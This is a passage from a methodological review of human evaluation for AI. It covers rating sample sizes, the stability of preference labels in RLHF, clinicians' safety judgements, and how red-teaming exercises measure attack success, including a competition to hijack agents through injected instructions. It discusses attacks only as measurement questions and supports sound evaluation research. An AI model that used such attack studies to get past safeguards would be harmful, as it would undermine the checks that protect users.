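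Some of the recommended designs would be unwise in practice. On DICES, 500 ratings at 80 per item cover about six conversations. For the third question about job tweets, 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. A sample that small can work in the simulator because model B gets the same proportion of noise on every item. A real chatbot might be excellent on most topics and dangerous on a few, and six conversations would probably miss the dangerous ones.

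The best K also depends on whether researchers want a low p-value or a narrow confidence interval. For total variation, p-values were lowest with dozens or hundreds of ratings per item, but confidence intervals were narrowest with one to ten. A team that wants to estimate the size of a difference might therefore collect far fewer ratings per item than one that only wants to detect it.

A budget of 1,000 ratings is also too small when models are closer in quality. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), a related study of numerical ratings, simulated smaller differences between models. It measured how far each model's average score for an item was from the human average. Even with 1,000 items, detecting the better model took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings.

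They also tested a measure called Wins, the share of items on which one model is closer to the human average than the other. It benefited more from extra items than from extra ratings per item. If model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12, A wins, and it would still win if more ratings changed its error to 0.11. Extra ratings often change the errors without changing which model wins, whereas every new item adds another comparison.

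### Keeping track of who gave each rating

*Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as if it came from a new person. In most real datasets, each rater judges many items, so one strict rater affects all of them. Pandita and colleagues dealt with this in their May 2026 follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*.

This time they built simulated datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing items and raters at random from real datasets, with repeats allowed. In one version, they drew a new set of raters for each conversation. In another, they drew one set of raters and used their ratings for every conversation, so a strict rater remained strict throughout.

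On DICES, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when raters' identities were ignored and 0.045, just below the 0.05 threshold, when they were tracked. For the average gap between the model's percentages and the raters', tracking identities raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100. Since 100 was the highest number tested, the true optimum may be higher.

The toxicity dataset differs in that each small group of people rated a whole batch of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues kept those groups together, the smallest sufficient budget rose from 500 ratings to 2,500 for four of the eight measures, including accuracy. For three others it doubled to 1,000. The best K for accuracy remained 1, so keeping track of raters does not always favour more ratings per item.

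Smaller differences between models again required much more data. In simulations that kept track of raters, accuracy no longer produced a significant result on DICES at any budget up to 50,000 ratings when the noise in model B fell from 30% to 20%.

The follow-up, like any study that reuses old ratings, cannot capture opinions that nobody in the original dataset held. If five people rated each comment, bootstrapping 20 raters for it only repeats those five. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results resembled those from the toxicity data, which suggests that part of the difference between the datasets comes from the number of raters available.

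Nobody has yet confirmed the recommended designs by collecting new ratings. Pandita and colleagues say this was beyond their laboratory's budget, and *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) lists it as future work. Until someone does it, the simulations are better evidence about which measures need more raters than about exactly how many they need.

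### Why translation researchers prefer one rating per item

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, they recommend collecting one rating per item and using the savings to rate more items.

Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents from English into German and Chinese. A formula scored the translations by the type and severity of their errors. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated every system's version of each document. Altogether, the translators produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

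Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured how often a second study preserved the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first, so a single reversal counted as a failure. For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

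The variance formula predicts this result for an average score. Covering twice as many documents halves the item term and leaves the residual term unchanged. The rater term also stays the same because the pool of translators does. A second rating would help more if it brought in new people, but in these studies it came from the same six or seven translators.

The two groups were also measuring different things. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by average quality, so they did not need to know how opinion divided on any one document. Two translators often ranked the systems differently on a single document, but much more similarly across all the documents they shared. For Chinese, the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.85. Total variation depends instead on how opinion splits within each item, which averaging over more items cannot reveal.

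The number of raters each item needs probably also depends on how subjective the judgment is. Translators who follow detailed guidelines to look for mistakes will often find the same ones. People judging whether a joke is offensive have less guidance and may sincerely disagree. Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may not suit raters with less expertise, and they compared only one rating per item with two.

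Their most useful finding for safety research may be that rankings were far more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document than when the researchers assigned translations without restriction. For German, stability roughly doubled. Assigning the work this way costs nothing extra and removes much of the effect of some translators being stricter than others. A safety team comparing several chatbots could likewise have the same person score all their replies to a given prompt.

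For most comparisons of average harm or helpfulness, Riley and colleagues offer the better starting point, provided the team recruits plenty of raters. A team that wants to know whether a model recognises minority objections needs many ratings per item, as *Forest vs Tree* recommends. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, gives a rough idea of how many. Kohli trained models to judge how two sentences relate logically, using a dataset with 100 human judgements of each item. With about ten ratings per item, the models achieved most of the improvement in matching the spread of opinion, but they needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about. The numbers for safety ratings might be higher or lower.

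### Planning and analysing a study

These calculations are another reason to store every rating with an anonymous rater ID. If a published dataset contains only majority labels, or lists ratings without IDs, nobody can later work out how much of the variation came from differences between raters.

With IDs, researchers can fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between conditions while allowing raters and items to vary. Judd and colleagues recommend such models for experiments with more than one random factor. In the statistical language R, a comparison of two models might look like this:

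score ~ model + (model | rater) + (model | item)

The first "model" term estimates the average difference between the two AI models. The first bracket allows some raters to be stricter than others, and some to favour one AI model more than others do. The second bracket does the same for items. The standard error of the difference then reflects the sampling of both raters and items. For yes-or-no ratings, researchers would use a logistic version. Chang and Lane's *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* is a tutorial without the mathematics.

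A mixed-effects model cannot make up for a lack of raters. Even if researchers could measure each rater's strictness perfectly, an estimated rater variance of 0.05 from five raters would be compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.41. With 20 raters, the range would be about 0.03 to 0.11.

A pilot study can supply the variances for the formula. Researchers might have 20 people from the intended pool rate the same 30 items, then fit the model and calculate the standard error for each design they can afford. They can include costs, since training one more specialist may be more expensive than collecting another hundred ratings from someone already trained. For measures other than averages, they can use the pilot data in a simulation instead of the formula.

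The estimates do not have to be exact. In the earlier example, where the best K is 22, a pilot with 20 raters could give a K anywhere from 17 to 33. Either extreme would raise the standard error only from 0.069 to about 0.072. Using the customary five raters would raise it to 0.104.

A developer may be able to find only six psychiatrists to judge conversations about self-harm. If their strictness varies as in the example, the standard error will stay above 0.09 however many conversations they read. The developer can still treat the six as fixed and report what this panel concluded, but should not present the result as the judgement of psychiatrists in general.

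## Whether preference labels are stable and measure what they are used for

The calculations in the last section treat variation not explained by items or raters as noise that averages out as ratings accumulate. That is reasonable only if raters have a stable preference to measure. A crowdworker who picks one reply today and the other a few days later may have made a slip, or may never have had a preference. A rater who picks the same reply every time may still be rewarding its confident tone rather than its accuracy.

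### From labels to a reward

Developers usually train on preference labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict the labels and scores the main model's replies. To connect scores with labels, they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

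R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two replies. If they are equal, the formula predicts people choose A half the time. If R_A is higher by 1, the prediction is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, so if 75% of the labels for a pair favour A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

That 75% could come about in several ways. Three-quarters of the raters might firmly prefer A and the rest B. Every rater might lean towards A and choose it three times in four. Or half might firmly prefer A while the other half click at random. The reward gap is 1.1 in each case, even though the random clicks contain no information about what anyone values.

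Random clicking does limited damage. If 90% of people with an opinion prefer reply A, and 30% of all labels are random, A still gets 78% of the labels, and its log-odds of being chosen fall from 2.2 to 1.3. The damage is greater when people without an opinion share a habit. Suppose 60% of people with an opinion prefer A, but 30% of the labels come from people with no opinion who always pick the longer reply, B. A then gets only 42% of the labels, and the reward model scores B higher.

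### Answers without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey that had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers at one date barely predicted their answers at the next. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well over four years than over two. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the answers matched about equally well over both periods. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest were answering more or less at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes.

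Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability in people's survey answers, and that their views looked far more stable after he corrected for measurement error. If an answer has no opinion behind it, a developer should discard it, but if people can't interpret the question reliably, the developer should rewrite the question.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 review that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations come to mind. In his experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a small chance of a large win, then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. A rater might likewise choose reply A in a side-by-side comparison but rate reply B higher on a scale.

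Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to RLHF in *Position*. They argue that researchers have worked hard on how to combine preference labels without first checking that the labels record preferences. They accept that many labels do, particularly when one reply is clearly better, but they are concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden judgements, such as whether a political answer is neutral.

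They add a third problem, a lack of measurement invariance, which means a question measures different things in different groups. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the difference.

### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency using two public datasets in which individuals had judged nearly the same thing more than once. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be for an AI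 to answer them.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had judged. To measure similarity, they used a program to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and the cutoff for keeping a pair was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

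In the most striking case, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the model politely offered help. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request that the researchers considered equivalent.

They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts, such as a high score for a reply that merely repeated the user's message, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

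### How far the numbers can be trusted

A paper about the validity of measurements should itself measure what it means to, and in several places this one doesn't.

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the rater scored different replies and may have been right to score them differently. The paper does not report how many of all 683 pairs had identical replies, so readers cannot calculate how often raters contradicted themselves about the same text.

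The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The more likely explanation is that the two figures describe different data, although a median can also exceed the overall rate if a few consistent raters supply most of the pairs. In an appendix, the same 0.9 cutoff applied to PRISM gives 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The paper does not explain why this pool is 64 times larger than the one behind the 19.9% figure.

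The average gap between scores, 23.7 points, also seems to come from the larger pool. If four-fifths of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by more than 60 on average, but the 44 cases the researchers examined differed by 35. PRISM showed people up to four models' replies to their opening message and asked them to score each one. If the larger pool includes such replies, much of its inconsistency comes from raters scoring good replies higher than bad ones.

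Even the 44 exact repeats may not show opinions changing over time. After the opening message, Kirk and colleagues showed raters two replies from the same model at each turn, and these could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, the user thanks the model, and it mentions the investment tips it has just given. That exchange is unlikely to have occurred in two separate conversations, so the rater probably saw the same reply twice on one screen and scored the copies 100 and 50. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might come from a slider left in the middle.

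The researchers chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are. They also classified the cases themselves, and they labeled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They present this as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But their main test for a non-attitude was whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so the result is close to circular. They acknowledge that they selected inconsistent cases and that their classifications were subjective. Independent coders could have tested how much the classifications depended on who made them.

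The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of prompts. A single researcher judged three pairs equivalent and expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful in the other four, yet all seven pairs count towards the 35.7%. Similar prompts in this dataset will often differ in harm by design, because Li and colleagues generated them as sets of variations ranging from harmless to harmful. Based on the appendix, about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were cases in which a rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researcher also considered more harmful. If these are not counted as inconsistencies, the rate falls to about 20%.

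The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. Raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. For a pair about finding flaws in software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49, so the individual differences cancelled out. For the reactor pair, the averages were 80 and 65. Adding raters would not remove a shift like that, but it comes from one pair, and some raters may have seen a real difference between the requests.

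### The claim that filtering changes the labels

According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. If correct, this would be the paper's most important result for safety, because it would mean unreliable raters often decide what counts as harmful.

The filter judges raters' consistency without using repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of that rater's scores. They counted more variation as more inconsistency. But the prompts in a theme range from mild to severe, so a rater who scores nearly everything about self-harm at 90 will look more consistent than one who gives 10 to a request for safety advice and 90 to a request for instructions, even if the second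 rater would give exactly the same scores next week.

This could also explain why the "consistent" half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average. Strict raters may simply have less room to vary because they give high scores to most prompts in a harmful theme. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive.

The 18.6% also appears to add together the label changes from two ways of filtering raters, although no developer would use both. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from everyone, changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The paper doesn't compare these results with removing a random half of the raters, which would presumably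 change some labels too, since PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts.

The researchers anticipate several objections, including that a better statistical model could account for the inconsistency, for instance by giving each rater a reliability parameter in Bradley-Terry. They agree that such models exist, but reply that a non-attitude should be discarded, whereas a constructed preference contains some information and a faulty question needs rewriting. That seems right, but their second reply, that the inconsistency leans towards permissive judgements and so is not ordinary noise, depends on the doubtful filter.

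Another objection is that the raters were not paying attention. The researchers answer that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and judged unambiguous items sensibly. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed any of three checks, and the rest rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7. This rules out general carelessness in that study, but someone can pass three checks and still lose concentration during an hour-long task.

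Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that nobody has tested whether filtering or reweighting labels in this way produces a better reward model, so for now the case for their method rests more on the older psychology research than on these two datasets.

### A cleaner test of stability

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested stability more directly. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT, with one reply in each pair written with access to personal details and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

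With 75 comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 77%, and the uncertainty is greater because only ten people took part. The researchers thought the difference was large enough to justify testing their reward model on only the "much better" labels. This improves the quality of the labels but excludes the close calls, where a developer may most need guidance.

A repeat rate alone cannot show whether people lack preferences or hold weak ones. Ignoring ties, a 68% repeat rate would result if 36% of choices were firm and the rest were random. It would also result if people had a weak preference in every pair and chose the option they preferred 80% of the time. In the second case, all the labels are informative, and the Bradley-Terry model handles them well. Researchers would have to ask about each pair several times to tell the two cases apart.

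### Whether clinicians prefer the safer reply

A stable preference does not necessarily track safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians' preferences do, using 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries. The clinicians judged replies from 13 models to medical questions in 76 specialties, without knowing which model wrote each reply. They chose the better reply and scored each one from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content.

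For about 5,000 comparisons, the researchers could set a clinician's choice beside the same clinician's scores:

| Quality | Chosen reply scored higher | Scored the same | Scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues combine the last two columns and stress that in 46% of choices, the clinician had not scored the preferred reply as less harmful. In most of those cases, the clinician had scored the two replies as equally harmful. When clinicians did score one reply as less harmful, they preferred it about 93% of the time, which is much better than the paper's title suggests.

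The 93% may be too high, because the same person made both judgements. A clinician who likes a reply may give it better marks for everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Having one clinician choose and another score the replies for safety would avoid this.

The ties could still matter a great deal. Rewarding the clearer of two safe replies does no harm, but if both replies are dangerous, the label trains the reward model to favour the more appealing one, and the developer cannot tell from the label that both are dangerous. The paper does not separate ties between safe replies from ties between dangerous ones.

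Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Harmlessness and accuracy scores together reached 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness, which the paper calls surface features, reached 0.59, and all the features combined reached 0.73. The two sets overlap heavily, since their separate figures add up to 1.14. Completeness is also an odd thing to call a surface feature in medicine, because a patient can die if an answer leaves out a warning sign.

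The comparisons between whole models are weaker evidence. The most preferred model had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, but the models had answered different questions, and some had to interpret images. One chart shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failures, but the correlation calculated from the published figures for each model is close to zero. The paper also reports failure rates of 23% for short replies and 50% for long ones, although no model it lists has a failure rate above 18%. Until the researchers explain these discrepancies, the comparisons within each clinician's own judgements are the ones to rely on.

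Developers can learn from the study's design regardless of its results. Asking raters for a separate safety score takes them slightly longer, but it shows when they prefer a reply they consider unsafe.

### Cheap checks

The simplest way to check stability is to show raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at those rates would require each rater to judge roughly 200 items or more. Crowdworkers often judge far fewer, but their repeats can still be pooled. Pooling 500 repeats would measure the group's consistency to within about four percentage points. Twenty repeats from one person would measure that person's consistency only to within about 18 points,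 so a developer should be slow to dismiss a rater because of them.

Researchers can test whether position affects people's choices by showing them the same two replies again, swapping the order on some repeats and keeping it on others. If people choose the same reply 80% of the time when the order is kept and 70% when it is swapped, position probably accounts for the difference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) swapped the order on some repeats after a long delay and found people's ratings highly stable, but they were rating how similar two replies were, which is probably easier than deciding which is better.

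Order effects look more serious for AI judges than for people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time, while all three AI judges favoured it. Some people could still favour the first reply and others the second, with the two cancelling out in the average. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of AI judges' verdicts when they had to pick a winner. Where ties are allowed, the paper counts full reversals separately from changes between a preference and a tie, and studies of human raters could do the same.

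Rewording an item tests whether people respond to its meaning. It is hard to change the words without changing the question. Ghafouri and colleagues present "harmful" and "dangerous" as interchangeable, but an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. Several people should agree that two versions are equivalent before any rater sees them. Researchers can then give each version to a random half of the raters to see whether the wording shifts the average rating. They can also give both versions to the same people, some days apart, to see how much individuals' answers change.

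Raters should also be able to decline to judge an item. If many of them choose "I can't judge this", the question may need an expert or a clearer rule. But in a 2002 study of surveys, Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that offering "no opinion" did not make the remaining answers more reliable, and that it seemed to attract people who wanted to avoid the effort of answering. Raters who are paid the same for declined items don't lose money by being honest, but they may still skip items to save effort. A developer could offer the option to a random half of the raters and use the repeated items to check whether their labels are more stable than the other half's.

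## How instructions and success criteria shape red-teaming results

Unlike raters, who judge finished text, red-teamers write one side of the conversation. What they write depends on who they are, how they are paid and what the researchers ask for, so an attack success rate depends on these factors as well as on the model. In psychology's terms, a red-teaming exercise is an experiment with participants, instructions, incentives and an outcome measure, and a replication would have to match all four.

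### What a repeat would have to hold fixed

The Anthropic exercise mentioned in the introduction is among the best documented. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 red-teaming attempts on models that differed in size and safety training. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul to make chatbots express the stereotype that people from these universities are less able.

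| | Ganguli and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Make the model behave badly, on almost any topic | Elicit one stereotype, after 20 minutes of training |
| Choice of model | Random assignment | Participant's choice |
| Time | As many sets of five conversations as people wanted | 45 minutes |
| Pay | Mostly $7.50 to $9.50 per set | $38 per session |
| Judge of success | The attacker, from 0 to 4 | The attacker, on four points plus "ambiguous" |

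Changing any of these rows could change the result. The Korean participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if ambiguous attempts count as failures, 76% if they are excluded, and 80% if they count as successes. Most participants struggled until one attempt worked and then improved quickly, and 14 of the 20 said they needed more time. A repeat with 90-minute sessions might therefore find a higher success rate for the same chatbots. Kim and colleagues had less reason to standardise the models because they mainly wanted to know how the work affects red-teamers, whose distress rose.

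Pay also affects red-teaming results. Ganguli and colleagues paid most red-teamers per set of conversations, and some reused one stock request with a word or two changed, which let them finish more sets per hour. Hourly pay would probably have produced fewer but more varied attempts.

Even a description like "professional red-teamers" can cover a wide range of experience. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), 17 practitioners in China described their work. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, while others had up to four years.

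### Why one person's attempts are not independent

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts in the Anthropic exercise, an average of some 620 each. If one of them relies on a kind of request that a model always refuses, the 600 or so failures after the first few add very little information.

The intraclass correlation can express this. Here it is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person. If P people each make m attempts and the correlation is ρ, their attempts contain about as much information on the overall success rate as this many independent ones:

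Pm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 people, 620 attempts each and an illustrative correlation of 0.1 between attempts by the same person, the 31,000 attempts provide about as much information as 490 independent ones. Doubling the attempts per person would barely raise the 490, because it can't exceed 50 / 0.1 = 500. Recruiting another 50 people would double the figure.

Later exercises have been just as uneven. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on a public platform of security challenges. The median person made 18 attempts and the most active made 37,698, nearly 18% of the total. People also chose which challenges to attempt, and about a quarter of all attempts went to the hardest one, where only 0.03% succeeded. The overall success rate was 1.97%, but without that challenge it would have been about 2.6%.

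Comparisons between models are less affected, because a skilled attacker who faces several models raises the success rate for all of them. Ganguli and colleagues assigned models at random, and their main results held when they also fitted a mixed-effects model that gave each person a separate baseline. But this analysis treated a person's skill as the same against every model, so it could miss a prolific attacker whose favourite approach worked on only one.

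*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to hijack AI agents through instructions hidden in material they read. Most of the models faced between 130 and 160 attackers each, and the success rate did not clearly correlate with the number of attackers. The paper concludes that differences in the success rate reflect the models themselves. That is plausible, but the number of attackers is a poor measure of their skill or effort, and the paper acknowledges that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. Participants could also reuse attacks that had worked on other models, so the results for different models were not fully independent.

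### What changes when the instructions change

Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen ways that instructions differed across the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed. Some concern the text, such as its length, how precisely it names a harm, and whether it gives examples or defines what counts as harmful. Others concern how the exercise is set up, such as time limits, incentives and the expertise participants need.

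The paper then tested some of these differences in a simulation, starting with the instructions from five exercises with human red-teamers, including Anthropic's. A language model rewrote each exercise's instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. An AI attacker generated 100 attempts from each set and used them against five models, for 22,500 attempts in all. An AI judge scored the 20,812 that produced a valid reply.

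| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names the harm broadly | 18.3% |
| Names it at a middle level of detail | 16.1% |
| Names it precisely | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |

All four properties were statistically significant. The kind of harm also mattered, with a typical change in it multiplying the odds of success by 1.24 in the statistical model, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. If that holds more widely, two companies testing equally safe models could report different success rates just because one asked about physical harm and the other about psychological harm.

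The evidence on the effects of examples and definitions is much weaker than 20,812 attempts would suggest. Whether the instructions had examples or a definition depended on which of the five original texts they came from. The averages imply that two of the five had examples. Even if examples made no difference, those two texts would have the two highest success rates by chance one time in ten. Studies that draw conclusions about language in general from a few words have the same problem. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the texts could explain these results. They found the same patterns with a more capable AI attacker, but that does not make up for the small number of texts.

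The evidence on the level of detail is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied it within every text. But its effect was inconsistent, as precise instructions had the highest success rate for psychological harm and the lowest for physical harm and harm to autonomy. Each kind of harm had only one precise version, so the result may depend on the particular harms the researchers chose.

Any conclusion about human red-teamers is an inference. Feffer and colleagues compare their results to the framing effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1981. People chose differently between identical options depending on whether the options were described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Instructions that name a different harm change the task itself, so a different result is less surprising. The effects of wording also may not carry over to people. The researchers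 suggest that a formal definition of harm lowers success because it triggers a model's safety training. People have no such training, so the same definition might help them target the harm more accurately. Examples seem more likely to affect people and models similarly, since people also imitate what they see, but that could lead a human team to make many similar attempts.

Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly assigning each half of a group of human red-teamers a different version of the instructions. Until someone does, the safest course is to publish the instructions with the results and use the same instructions for every model in a comparison.

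### Who decides what counts as success

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let people use their own judgement. They then had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the scale the attacker had used. Agreement among all four raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The attackers' judgements therefore seem to have differed somewhat from the reviewers', perhaps because the attackers knew what they had been trying to achieve.

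The choice of measure also affected a headline result. According to the paper's abstract, models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger. An automated harmlessness score showed this trend, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The score came from a preference model, and the RLHF models had been trained to score highly on that kind of model, so the measure favours them by design, as acknowledged in a footnote. The larger models may have been safer, but the attackers' ratings, which are more independent evidence, do not show it.

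Automated judges now make most of the decisions about whether an attack succeeded, and researchers rarely explain what the judges count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five contained an original definition of harm and 23 contained none. In most of the others, researchers borrowed a definition or left the decision to the judge.

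To see how much this matters, they applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, two older open-weight models. The first author labelled the replies too, using written rules fixed in advance. The success rates for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Both extremes came from the same 520 replies by Llama 3:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
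| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Researchers could have concluded that Llama 2 was the weaker model if they used the HarmBench classifier, or the stronger one if they used OpenAI's moderation tool. The human labels showed little difference between the two models, and the other six judges put them within a percentage point of each other.

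Only the moderation tool's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03), yet it is the less believable of the two. The tool flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human had not counted as successes, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool evaluates only the reply, so it can flag a refusal as dangerous because it mentions a bomb. Given the p-value, the gap is unlikely to be sampling error, but it comes largely from the tool's mistakes.

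The HarmBench classifier's low figure for Llama 3 is less clearly a mistake. It missed 16 of the 26 replies that the human counted as successes, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Judges can reasonably differ over whether an attack succeeds when the model follows a harmful request or only when its reply could cause harm. A ridiculous fake news story follows the request but may not be able to cause harm.

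The human labels also depend on how success was defined. For weapons and hacking, the rules counted any reply that gave steps as a success, even if the steps would not work, while fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm. Only one person applied these rules, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. The judges' agreement with these labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81, and a different human labeler could have changed which judge looked best. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a reference point rather than as the truth.

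The cutoff between success and failure is another analysis choice that can change the result. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. These choices matter less when the true difference is large. The researchers also tested a much stronger attack, and all eight judges gave it a higher success rate than the first, by between 58 and 91 percentage points.

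### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to measure.

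Comparisons often fail the first condition because one side gets more tries. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The first method generated 392 replies to each request and kept the most harmful-looking one, while the rival generated only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

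Red-teaming by humans can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Ganguli and colleagues showed attackers two replies at every turn and asked them to pick the more harmful one. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, at least one of the two will be harmful 19% of the time. Someone who repeated the exercise with one reply per turn would probably find a lower success rate and might wrongly attribute the difference to the model.

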